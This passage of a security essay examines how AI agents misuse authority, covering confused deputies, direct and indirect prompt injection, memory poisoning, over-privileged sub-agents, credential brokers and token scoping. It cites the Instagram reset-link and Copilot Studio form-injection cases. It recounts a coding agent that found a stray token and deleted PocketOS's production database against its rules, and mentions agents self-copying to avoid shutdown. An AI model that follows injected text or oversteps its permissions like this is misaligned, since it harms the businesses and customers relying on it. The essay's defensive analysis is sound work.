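In other words, the user may not reach the target, the agent may, and the agent does so for the user. Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks a company's agent to show all employee salaries:

1. The employee has logged in, so the system knows who is asking.
2. The employee has no permission to read the HR database, so (employee, HR database) ∉ *R*.
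3. The agent does have permission, because it carries out administrative tasks, so (agent, HR database) ∈ *R*.
4. The agent runs the query under its own permissions and shows the employee the result.

If the head of HR had typed the same words, the agent could have run the same query and done nothing wrong. The database cannot distinguish the two cases because both queries come from the agent's account. Better login security wouldn't help, since the employee is who they claim to be. The agent should have acted with the employee's permissions, not its own.

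The shop must define each target as a particular action, such as "refund $40 on order 1042 to the original card". No customer may use the payment service directly, but the agent may. If the target were "the payment service", every refund would therefore meet the condition for a confused deputy, including the legitimate $40 for the broken kettle. The shop's rule entitles the buyer to that refund but not to one of $400. The permissions in the framework don't mention amounts, so the shop would have to write them into its list of targets.

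Siu and colleagues also define a secure action in general terms. The action must, among other things, serve the user's task, and each instruction behind it must either come from an authenticated source or lead to an action that serves the task. Any action that meets the first condition also meets the second, so the source test never rules out an action on its own. In one of their examples, a recipe website contains text telling a shopping agent to pay with a particular card. They call this a violation, but the payment would pass the source test because it serves the user's request.

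Whoever secures an agent should check separately whether the person making the request is entitled to the action. This is one of the easier checks because it needs the user's identity, the proposed action and a list of permissions, all of which ordinary software can handle. By contrast, Siu and colleagues say that working out which text caused a model to propose an action remains an open research problem, and that judging whether an action serves a task may go wrong when an attacker is trying to mislead the judge.

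### A user asks for more than they may have

Suppose the buyer of the kettle asks for $400 back on order 1043, which belongs to another customer. The model treats the request as valid and proposes the refund, and the payment service pays it. The buyer had no right to the money and the agent was able to send it, so the formal condition holds. The buyer may simply have mistyped the order number.

A more determined customer might tell the agent to ignore the shop's instructions, which Siu and colleagues call direct prompt injection. In their example, a customer tells a service agent to disregard its instructions and explain the company's secret pricing algorithm. An internal auditor could legitimately make the same request. A program that checks what the requester is entitled to would refuse the $400 whatever the customer's motive.

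Meta's AI support tool for Instagram, High Touch Support, made this kind of mistake on a large scale in 2026. The tool helped people who were locked out of their accounts and could send them a password reset link. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system did not properly verify that the email address a person gave matched the one on the account. People who gave a different address could therefore receive a reset link for somebody else's account. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password.

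The Decoder, citing Meta's filing in Maine, reports that the campaign ran for nearly seven weeks and affected 20,225 accounts. According to Krebs on Security (2026), intruders briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, among others.

The Decoder and This Week in Security both describe the total as "at least" 20,225, but it may be a maximum. Meta's letter gives 37 affected users in Nebraska as an upper bound, because some of the logins may have been by the accounts' real owners. SecurityWeek describes the same counting method and caveat. It is safer to read the total as the number of accounts that Meta thinks were probably taken over, with some false alarms among them.

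The Decoder also quotes a description of the incident as a textbook confused deputy, which seems right. The requester had no right to reset the account's password, but the support system did, and it used that right on the requester's behalf. As Meta describes the incident, nobody needed to steal a credential or break any encryption.

Meta says that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path. This explanation is plausible, although Meta has an obvious interest in describing the incident as an ordinary bug and not a failure of its AI. It would mean that the part of the system responsible for checking entitlement failed to do so, regardless of the model's output. Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the outstanding reset links. Before relaunching the tool, it plans to make the system verify the email address before starting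 any reset, a check that would work whether or not an AI was involved in the request.

### Text that the agent reads asks for the action

An attacker can instruct the agent without talking to it, by putting text in something the agent reads. Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and the agent opens the courier's tracking page. An attacker has added text to the page saying that the shop has changed banks and that support staff must update the payout account. The model treats this text as an instruction and proposes the change. The customer doesn't know this has happened.

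Siu and colleagues define this as indirect prompt injection when the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. The second condition matters because agents often have to follow instructions written by strangers. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe that says to bake at 350°F, the agent should use that temperature. The courier's page may also say that the customer must report damage within 14 days, and the agent should pass that on. A filter that removed every instruction from outside text would make the agent much less useful.

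Injected text can also take effect long after the agent reads it, because some agents keep notes between conversations. Siu and colleagues describe a malicious document that makes an agent remember that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights. When Alice later asks for data, the agent acts on the false note. The shop's agent might have a similar note saying that a certain customer has approval for refunds to any bank account. Someone investigating the bad refund weeks later would find nothing suspicious in the conversation from the day it was made.

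A real flaw of this type affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. In January 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced it as CVE-2026-21520, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Microsoft says attackers could view sensitive information over the network without logging in, and its severity rating assumes they needed no action from a user.

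The record doesn't describe how the agent behaved, but the security firm Capsule Security gave more detail in April. Capsule found that text entered in forms on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents within a company, could override an agent's instructions and make it send data to an attacker's server, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). The article reports a similar weakness in Agentforce, an agent product from Salesforce. ThreatCluster's *Microsoft and Salesforce Address AI Agent Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities*, a summary compiled from other outlets, says that Capsule's Copilot finding is the vulnerability in Microsoft's CVE and that both companies have patched their products.

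This is weaker evidence of harm than the Instagram case. Researchers showed that the attack was possible, but an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attached to Microsoft's record, listed no exploitation two days after publication. The authority problem is the same in both cases, however. The agent that processed the form could read company data that the stranger who filled it in could not.

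Microsoft filed the flaw under command injection, a long-established category for programs that let outside text become part of a command. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can usually fix command injection by keeping data and commands strictly apart, whereas a language model receives both as text. Filters and extra instructions stop some attacks but not all. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the most effective defence that Siu and colleagues cite still let through about one in eight of the attacks that had worked without it. Those tests used older models, so current ones may fail at a different rate.

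Even a low failure rate can be a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1%, an attacker who sends 100 messages has about a 63% chance of getting at least one bad action, and one who sends 300 has about a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists a message once will often resist it again, but an attacker can learn from each failed attempt and change the wording. To interpret a reported injection rate, we need to know how many attempts the attacker had, whether they could adapt, and whether the test counted a bad tool call as soon as the model proposed it or only after the harness carried it out.

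### A sub-agent inherits more authority than its task needs

Agents often hand part of their work to other agents. Suppose the shop's agent starts a sub-agent to read the courier's web page and report whether the kettle arrived damaged. The sub-agent only needs to read that page, but the harness starts it with the same tools as the main agent, so it can also issue refunds and change the payout account.

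If the page contains injected text, the sub-agent can now act on it directly. The shop can also lose money without an attacker. For example, the sub-agent reads that the parcel was damaged in transit and refunds $40. It then reports the damage to the main agent, which refunds another $40. Each refund looks reasonable to the agent that made it, but together they break the shop's rule of one refund per order.

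Operating systems that give permissions to whole user accounts have the same weakness. Miller and colleagues point out that, to give a program only the permissions it needs, the system has to treat each running copy as a separate party with its own permissions. Likewise, a harness that treats the main agent and all its sub-agents as one account cannot record that one of them is allowed only to read a tracking page.

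A sensible upper limit for a sub-agent is

permissions of the sub-agent ⊆ what the customer may ask for ∩ what the main agent may do ∩ what the subtask needs.

For the sub-agent in the example, the last set contains only the tracking page, so it gets no access to refunds. There is no standard way to enforce such a limit across a chain of agents. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers one agent working for one user. It doesn't specify how a user's permissions should carry over when agent A gives a task to agent B, or whose permissions should count when B acts.

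### The agent decides that a forbidden step would help

Sometimes nobody asks for the forbidden action. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle is entitled to $40, but the refund fails because the original card has expired. The model, which has instructions to resolve complaints, finds a bank account number in one of the customer's old messages and proposes to send the money there. The shop has a rule against this because account numbers in messages are easy to fake, though the payment may turn out well if the account still belongs to the customer.

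Siu and colleagues distinguish several versions of this problem. In capability misuse, the agent is still working on the right task but takes a step the task doesn't call for. Their example is a cooking assistant that looks up the user's medical records when asked only for recipe ideas. In task drift, the agent moves on to a different task, as when the assistant buys a new pan because the recipe recommends that brand. The most serious version is agentic misalignment, in which an agent pursues a goal of its own, such as copying itself to another server to avoid being shut down.

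The expired card doesn't quite fit any of these. The refund to the old bank account serves the customer's request, and the agent hasn't changed its goal. A checker that tested only whether each step helps with the task might well approve it. So the shop also has to check whether its rule permits the step.

Agents can also use credentials that nobody meant for the task. In a hypothetical example from Siu and colleagues, an agent sees an administrator's credentials while debugging a database, remembers them, and uses them four days later for an unrelated job. Siu and colleagues argue that current benchmarks would miss this because they usually clear the agent's memory between tasks. Miller and colleagues' warning about the ring of keys would apply to an agent that finds several tokens on a server and tries each one until a request succeeds.

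Siu and colleagues also cite two test suites, ToolEmu and PropensityBench, in which agents chose dangerous operations that did not fit their stated objectives. These results show that models can do this without an attacker, but they don't measure how often it would happen with the shop's own agent and instructions.

Someone could also alter the model's weights or training data. Siu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their framework, but a model altered this way produces the same kind of tool call as a misled one.

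### Which of these are confused deputies

Hardy's compiler was a confused deputy because it used its own authority to reach a target chosen by someone who lacked that authority. People sometimes use the term more broadly for any misuse of an agent's authority.

| Cause | Who chooses the forbidden action | Confused deputy in Hardy's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for more than they may have | The user | Yes |
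| Injected text asks for it | Whoever wrote the text | Yes |
| A sub-agent inherits too much authority | The sub-agent, or someone who steers it | Only if someone without the authority steers it |
| The agent decides by itself | The model | No |
| Someone has tampered with the model | Whoever tampered with it | No |

Siu and colleagues would put injected text in a separate category, because their condition for a confused deputy concerns an authenticated user. That is a reasonable way to organise defences, since the shop can look up what a logged-in customer may do but can't look up the author of a web page. But Hardy's explanation covers both cases, because in each, a person borrows authority they don't have.

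A tampered model is closer to a Trojan horse, a program that abuses the authority of whoever runs it. Hardy calls this the companion problem to the confused deputy. The compiler's programmers made an honest mistake, but someone who writes a Trojan horse intends the harm.

The label matters because checking the requester's rights stops confused deputies but does much less to stop an agent that acts on its own. Suppose the buyer of the kettle asks only how long the warranty lasts, and the agent decides to refund the $40 as a gesture of goodwill. The buyer is entitled to a refund on that order, so (user, target) ∈ *R* and the formal condition for a confused deputy isn't met. The agent's refund request also satisfies every part of the shop's rule, so the payment service sends the money.

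## Letting the agent use a credential without seeing it

The shop's refund function decrypts the payment key inside the harness, the same program that runs everything else the model proposes. The model doesn't normally see the key, but it easily could. An error message may include the key, a developer may log whole requests while fixing a bug, or the agent may run a command that prints the program's settings. Once the key is in the conversation, the model can repeat it to a customer.

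A credential broker is a separate program that holds the key and attaches it to the agent's requests. The agent can still use the payment service, but it can't reveal the key because it never receives it.

### How a broker handles a refund

Suppose the shop gives its payment key to a broker and registers a connection called "payments", which records the payment service's address and where the key goes in a request. The customer with the broken kettle then asks for a refund.

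1. The model proposes a refund of $40 on order 1042. The harness turns this into a request that names the connection "payments" and contains no key.
2. The broker identifies the calling program and checks that it may use this connection.
3. The broker compares the request's destination with the address registered for the connection. If they differ, it refuses the request or sends it without the key.
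4. The broker decrypts the key and attaches it.
5. The broker sends the request to the payment service and receives the reply.
6. The broker removes any copy of the key from the reply and passes the rest to the harness. The model reads that the refund went through.

Without the check in step 3, injected text could lead the agent to send a "refund" request to the attacker's server, and the broker would deliver the key there. The cleaning in step 6 is necessary because some services repeat parts of a request, which can include the key, in their error messages. A redirect, which is a reply that tells the caller to try another address, can also bypass the check in step 3 if the broker follows it with the key attached.

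The shop also has to block everything except the broker from reading the key in Secrets Manager, or an agent that can run commands could still fetch it. The shop should then replace the key, because old copies may survive in logs.

### Where to put the broker

There are three common places for a broker, and the choice mostly determines how many credentials an attacker gets by breaking into it.

| Placement | What keeps the agent away from the keys | What an attacker gets by taking over the broker |
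|---|---|---|
| A process on the agent's machine | The operating system's separation between programs | The credentials for that machine's agents |
| A sidecar, a helper container beside the agent's own container | The separation between containers | Usually one agent's credentials |
| A central gateway on the network | The gateway runs on a different machine | The credentials of every agent it serves |

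CapSeal, the broker designed by Jin and colleagues, runs as a process on the agent's machine. The agent connects to it through a Unix domain socket, which links two programs on the same computer. The operating system identifies the calling process to CapSeal, so the agent can't impersonate another program. However, an attacker with administrator rights on the machine can read CapSeal's memory, and Jin and colleagues exclude that attacker from their threat model.

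*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) proposes sidecars for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. A scan of the company's machines in March 2026 found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file. It also found two other configuration files containing credentials that any program on the same machine could read. In the proposed design, the agent sends its request to an address on its own machine, where the sidecar adds the key and forwards the request. The sidecar also limits how often the agent may send requests, which destinations it may reach and how much data it may send.

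Maiti describes the whole architecture as deployed and reports results from 90 days of operation, but the company had not yet migrated to the sidecar. The latest machines in the paper kept their credentials in files with tighter permissions. The results therefore show that the company cleaned up exposed keys, but they don't measure how well the sidecar works.

A central gateway makes it easier to manage credentials for many agents, and it attracts attackers for the same reason, as the LiteLLM compromise showed. It can also mistake one customer for another. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes a flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud that SANS instructors Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson reported in February 2024. Defender had access to all of its customers' cloud accounts to scan them, and under certain conditions it could disclose one customer's security findings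 to outsiders. Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

Hartman's own proposal, CB4A, divides the gateway into two programs. One decides whether to grant a request but has no credentials, and the other issues credentials but acts only on the first program's signed approval. An attacker who takes over just one of them can't both approve a request and issue a credential for it.

Unlike the refund broker above, CB4A gives the agent a credential, though only a short-lived one. In Hartman's example, an agent that monitors a company's servers needs to read performance data from AWS, query a database, open a support ticket and send a message on Slack. To read the AWS data, it receives a read-only token that expires after 60 seconds. The agent must also sign its requests with a private key bound to the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

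Hartman argues that an attacker who hijacks the agent at that moment can't move on to the database or Slack, because the credentials for those services "do not exist yet". That is true if the attacker only steals the token, but an attacker who still controls the agent can ask the broker for the other tokens, since the agent needs all four services for its job. To stop this, the decision program would have to detect that the request is unusual, and Hartman, who is promoting the proposal, gives no measurements of how often it would.

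For a company with one agent on one server, a separate process or a sidecar is probably enough. A central gateway makes more sense for a company with dozens of agents, if it can protect the gateway properly.

### Testing whether the key stays hidden

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. The broker stores each connection as a "connector", and code that the agent runs receives only the connector's name.

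The team ran two experiments on 27 September 2026 in the product's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. One used a connector for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other a connector for GitHub. Before running them, the team wrote down a yes-or-no expectation for each probe.

A test like this needs two kinds of control. One is a positive control, which checks that the connector works, because a broker that never sends a key can't leak it either. Code in the sandbox requested the logged-in user's details from GitHub without supplying a key, and GitHub returned an authenticated identity, so something outside the code must have attached the credential.

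The negative controls checked whether the credential went anywhere else. The team sent requests to three public services that repeat back the headers they receive, and none returned an authorization header or anything that looked like a token. Requests for OpenAI's list of models failed because they carried no authentication, even while the GitHub connector was active.

The team also searched the sandbox for the key and found nothing in 20 environment variables, 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials, or the headers the code had prepared for GitHub. They then tried the internal addresses where programs running on AWS and Google Cloud can request temporary credentials. Both attempts timed out after six seconds, but Kenney and colleagues point out that a timeout doesn't prove the network blocks access.

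All 16 probes, in seven categories, came out as expected.

The FRED connector didn't work because someone had configured it to put the key in a header, but FRED requires the key in the request's web address. FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector works separately from whether it is secure, so this failure doesn't reduce the 16 out of 16. They report it as a limit of brokers, which can store a key safely and still send it in the wrong place.

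The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as a security test. Because no call to FRED succeeded, we can't tell whether the broker withheld the key from the other sites or never attached it to anything. The GitHub experiment, which had a working positive control, is much better evidence.

These are simple checks on one product by its makers. They support only the claim that ordinary code in the sandbox couldn't find the key and that the broker didn't send it to the unrelated sites in the test. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects or a connected service that becomes malicious, and they did not verify how the product encrypts its stored keys. They also ran no prompt injection attacks, and say doing so would be the most valuable next step.

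They did estimate how much the broker helps against eight threats. For each threat, they rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the worst possible score is 25.

| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| The agent sends a credential to another site | 20 | 4 |
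| The agent finds a credential where it runs | 20 | 4 |
| A connector has too many privileges | 20 | 15 |
| Someone reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or errors leak sensitive data | 16 | 8 |
| Someone misconfigures a connector | 9 | 6 |

The broker's developers assigned these scores using their own judgement, so a fall from 25 to 12 doesn't mean that the broker blocks half of all injections. But the order of the reductions is believable, and it isn't flattering to the product. The largest reductions are for threats in which somebody obtains the secret. The score for excess privilege barely changes because the broker doesn't change what the service accepts, so a token that can write data can still do so after the broker attaches it.

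### The key stays secret and the wrong refund goes through

Suppose the buyer of the kettle again asks for a $400 refund on somebody else's order, 1043, and the model treats the request as genuine. The harness passes the refund request to the broker, identifying the connection only by its name, "payments". The broker checks that the request comes from the shop's agent and is going to the registered address, then attaches the key and sends it. The payment service pays $400. The broker checks the reply for copies of the key, finds none and returns the confirmation.

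The broker did everything its designers intended. Nobody saw the key, but the shop lost $400.

This makes the broker a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The destination check confirms which service will receive the request, but not who wants the refund or whether they may have it.

A broker that forwards any request to an approved address can give the agent more power than it had before. The shop's old refund function could only issue refunds. If the harness can now send any request to the payment service, it can also request a change to the payout account, because that request goes to the same address. The shop should keep the narrow refund function in front of the broker or build equivalent limits into the broker.

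### Limiting what the broker will send

CapSeal takes the second approach. Jin and colleagues say that their broker shouldn't work as a general forwarding service, because an agent could redirect requests or hide things in parameters that nobody checks carefully. The agent instead has to ask for permission to do one type of thing:

1. The agent opens a session with the broker, which records the process at the other end of the socket.
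2. The agent says what it wants to do, which credential this needs and which limits should apply.
3. The broker checks the request against its policy. It may grant it, refuse it or require further approval.
4. If the broker grants the request, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only in this session and over this connection.
5. The agent uses the handle to ask for a specific action. The broker checks the limits, attaches the credential and performs the action.
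6. The broker adds the event to a log designed to reveal later tampering.

Each time the agent uses a handle, the request must include a recent timestamp, a value the agent has never used before, and a sequence number higher than the last one. This prevents someone who records a request from reusing it. Handles also expire, and the broker can limit how many times the agent uses one.

For web requests, the limits cover the method (such as GET to read or POST to submit), the host, the path, and the size and structure of the body. The paper's example allows only POST requests to one path on one host, with a body that fits the definition of a chat request. The broker also rejects any authorization header the agent tries to add.

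Jin and colleagues are stricter with SSH, a system for logging in to other computers and running commands on them. People often give a program access to a socket that signs login requests with an SSH key, so that the program can use the key without copying it. But an agent with access to that socket could log in to every server that accepts the key. CapSeal's broker instead runs the command itself, on a named host, as a named user and from an approved template. It also checks the server's cryptographic key, in case an attacker has redirected the connection to another machine. Tools that depend on forwarding SSH access would need to change.

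In the shop's case, suppose the broker's definition of a refund has fields for an order number and an amount but not for a bank account.

| Request from the agent | Broker that checks only the host | Broker that also checks method, path and structure |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 on order 1042 to the original card | Sends it | Sends it |
| Refund $400 on order 1043 | Sends it | Sends it |
| Refund $40 to a different account | Sends it | Refuses |
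| Change the payout account | Sends it | Refuses |
| Send a refund request to an attacker's server | Withholds the key | Refuses |

The stricter broker prevents some very costly mistakes, including the loss of the payout account. It still sends the $400 refund because a structural check confirms only that the amount is a number and that the order number is present. To refuse the request, the broker would need a rule about the values and a way to look up who bought what.

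Jin and colleagues built a prototype of CapSeal and compared it with two systems that hold their credentials directly, using fixed prompts and local web and SSH servers. When a prompt tried to make the agent reveal an API key, both comparison systems leaked it every time and CapSeal never did. No system leaked anything in the SSH version of the test, so CapSeal showed no advantage there.

The paper also tests whether each system can be made to use a credential outside its limits, for example by contacting the wrong host. None of the three systems, including CapSeal, allowed any of these actions. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 3.7% for each result, which corresponds to about 100 trials. Because no attack succeeded against any system, the test can't show whether CapSeal's limits prevent misuse. Judging by the design, the limits should work as described, since the broker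 applies them in ordinary code.

CapSeal completed all of the legitimate tasks and added little delay. Across 500 measured trials of each, the median time rose from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds for a web request and from 7.470 to 7.678 milliseconds for an SSH command. According to Maiti, a model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so nobody would notice the added delay.

Jin and colleagues also report that CapSeal was faster at the median than two other enforcement systems. That comparison is weaker because they reconstructed both systems from public descriptions. The slowest 5% of SSH commands took at least 10.5 milliseconds with CapSeal, a slightly higher cutoff than with any of the alternatives.

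Several parts of the paper describe work that has not been done yet. The prototype doesn't store keys in secure hardware or publish its log to an outside record, and Jin and colleagues did not run the full SSH test against remote hosts on a real network. In one passage, they describe a version of the broker that runs inside a protected area of the processor as an extension they have made, but they list it as future work in their limitations. They treat attacks through malicious tool descriptions as a separate experiment and report no results for them.

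### Keys that never leave their hardware

Some credentials, such as private keys, can stay permanently inside a chip that signs messages on request but has no function for revealing the key. The shop can't do this with its payment key, which it must send with each refund, but it could with an SSH key or a cryptocurrency wallet key. Ganesan proposes such hardware for agents' keys.

A thief can't copy the key from a device like this, but anyone who controls what the device receives can still get a signature. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar limit for tokens that make the caller prove it has a private key. The proof doesn't show that the model chose the tool for an authorised purpose. Ganesan's design therefore adds human approval for individual actions and limits that a person signs in advance.

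Thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit this way in February 2025, though no AI agent was involved. Bybit (2025) announced on the day of the theft that an attack had manipulated a routine transfer, "masked the signing interface", and taken more than 400,000 units of ether and a related token, worth over $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

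Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required signatures from at least three people, and it managed the wallet through a website called Safe{Wallet}. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what happened from the altered website code and the public blockchain:

1. The attackers changed the website's code through a Safe developer's compromised computer. The site worked normally for everyone except Bybit.
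2. When a Bybit employee went to sign a transfer, the code kept a copy of the intended transaction and sent a different one for signing.
3. The employee approved it. The code then put the original transaction back in place, so that the website would show the other signers what they expected.
4. The attackers collected the signatures and submitted the substituted transaction themselves. The wallet's program on the blockchain checked the signatures, which were valid, and accepted it.
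5. The transaction replaced the wallet's program with the attackers' own, and they emptied the wallet.

The attackers did not need to steal a signing key. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transaction on Ledger devices, which hold keys in hardware, without verifying its full details on those devices. Checking would have been hard because, as Rivas and colleagues show, the real and substituted transactions looked quite similar on a wallet's screen, and the part that mattered was a long string of characters that few people could read.

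Investigators know less about how the attackers got into Safe's systems. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) cites an interim report by the security firm Sygnia that points to a Safe developer's computer. According to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*, Safe dates that compromise to 4 February but says gaps remain because the attackers deleted their malware and the computer's command history. The gaps don't affect the point about the keys, because anyone can check on the blockchain that the wallet accepted the signatures.

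The comparison with an agent isn't exact, because Bybit's signers would have refused if they had understood what they were signing, whereas a misled model may correctly identify what an action does and still classify it as right. But the signing device, like a broker that checks only the host, protects the key without checking whether the request is legitimate.

Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service that checked each transaction against a set of rules might have prevented the theft. Bybit usually used this wallet for simple transfers to another of its own wallets, but the substituted transaction ran code at an unfamiliar address. A rule against running code at other addresses would have caught it, but would also have blocked a legitimate token transfer that Bybit made in January, so a list of approved addresses would have been more practical.

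### What changes after a leak or an attack

A broker makes the biggest difference when somebody steals a conversation or a log. Without one, the stolen text may include the payment key, which works for anyone until the shop replaces it. Companies are often slow to do this. Kenney and colleagues cite research that found many keys that owners had published in public code were still valid long afterwards. With a broker, the text contains the name "payments" instead of the key, or perhaps a CapSeal handle that works only in the original session. The text may still contain customers' names and addresses, so the shop has to protect its logs either way.

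The broker also makes it easier to stop an attack. Suppose the shop notices a run of strange refunds. If the agent could read the key, the shop must assume someone has a copy, replace the key, and update every program that uses it. If only the broker has the key, the shop can end the agent's session without replacing the key. CapSeal cancels a handle as soon as the broker receives the instruction. In Hartman's design, a token the agent already has might work for up to another minute.

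This is only safe while the broker is secure. If an attacker gets into the broker, the shop has to treat every key inside as stolen. In 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored for their applications. It advised the affected users to replace their secrets, although nobody had shown that the intruder took every one.

Cutting off the session also doesn't recover money the agent has already sent. If an attacker gets the agent to issue a $40 refund every minute, each on a different order, and nobody checks the account for eight hours, the shop loses $19,200 even though no one has seen its key.

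## Narrowing what the credential can do

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customers. Nobody had attacked the agent. It used a token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains, but Railway, the company's cloud provider, also accepted it for deleting data.

### How PocketOS lost its database

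Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published his account about 30 hours later as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. According to Crane:

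1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a disk that Railway attaches to a customer's service.
2. It went looking for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
3. It sent Railway a single request, called volumeDelete, with the token and the volume's identifier.
4. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the one that customers were using.

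The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane also asked the agent why it had done this. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule in its instructions against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a convincing explanation of an action without reporting what caused it. It is better evidence that the agent had the rule and that the rule didn't prevent the deletion. Crane says the quoted rule is consistent with Cursor's instructions and his own.

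Railway's version, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees about the stray token, the single call, and the token's access to everything in the account. Crane says he didn't know the token had that much access and that Railway didn't warn him when he created it. Abdelwahab largely concedes this, writing that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

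The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so the call destroyed both, and he quotes Railway's documentation to that effect. Abdelwahab says the call only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer.

They also differ on recovery, mainly because Crane wrote first, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back. So some copy survived, but Abdelwahab doesn't say which one Railway used, and Crane may still be right about the backups in the volume. Railway has since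 extended its dashboard's 48-hour undo to deletions made through its API.

### What encryption would have changed

The token lay readable on the disk. Disk encryption would have made no difference, because the computer was running.

PocketOS could also have encrypted the file, but if the developer's account could decrypt it, an agent running under that account could too. Encryption might still have hidden the token from a simple text search, and an agent that found nothing might have stopped and asked for help. PocketOS couldn't have relied on that, because an agent that searches for tokens can also run the command that decrypts one.

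A credential store that the agent could not read would have stopped this call, because the agent would have had no token to send. But the store would need to hold every Railway credential on the machine. In its guide to authentication for agents, Railway recommends that a coding agent use the login session that its command-line tool saves on the user's computer. If the agent could use a session like that, locking away the stray token would have achieved little. A broker that attached the token to any request for Railway would also have forwarded the deletion request.

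If the token had been limited to managing domains, the agent could still have found it, read it and sent it to Railway, but Railway would have refused to delete the volume. This protection doesn't depend on how PocketOS stored the token.

### Railway's levels of access

PocketOS probably couldn't have created that token. Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do everything. Abdelwahab replies that the right scope existed but the token creation flow didn't make it obvious. Railway's *Public API* and *Scopes & User Consent* suggest that both are partly right.

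| Credential | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access, in every workspace | Yes, as happened |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if the volume was in that workspace |
| Project token for production | One environment of one project | Probably |
| Project token for staging | One environment of one project | It shouldn't |
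| OAuth token with viewer access | Projects or workspaces that the user selects | It shouldn't |

The documentation describes project tokens as limited to one environment but lists no limit on what they can do there. If Crane's token managed the domains of production services, the narrowest suitable token would have been a production project token, which could probably have deleted the production database as well. The scope Abdelwahab has in mind would therefore have saved the data only if PocketOS had needed the token in a different environment. Crane is wrong that Railway can't limit a token to one environment, but right that it can't limit one to a single kind of operation.

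People also choose broad tokens for everyday reasons. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a thread on Railway's help forum, a user named jjao had a workspace token that kept failing. jjao was advised to use an account token instead, and it worked. One thread is little evidence of how often this happens. But unlike a token that is too narrow, which produces an error the same day, one that is too broad causes no trouble until somebody misuses it.

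Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's own MCP server, where the user chooses which projects to share and the tokens are short-lived. The server's fixed set of tools also rules out requests that nobody planned for. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong resource.

### Which limits to add first

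The easiest limit is usually to use separate keys for reading and writing. The shop's agent looks up orders all day and only sometimes pays a refund. If lookups use a key that can't make payments, a fault in the lookup code can't trigger one. The shop then has to store and replace two keys instead of one. Reading still carries risk, because a key that can read every order can expose every customer's address.

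The owner can also confine the credential to one project or environment. The PocketOS agent reportedly assumed it was working in staging, and a token limited to staging should have kept its mistake there. With this restriction, the owner needs a separate credential for each environment, and some jobs that cross environments will fail.

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen or forgotten token remains useful. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, so one left in an old file would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. However, renewing short-lived tokens usually requires a longer-lived refresh token, which also needs protecting. A short lifetime also does little to stop an agent from misusing a token that is still valid. An agent that issues one $40 refund a minute could send an attacker $2,400 before an hour-long token expires, and the harness may then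 renew the token.

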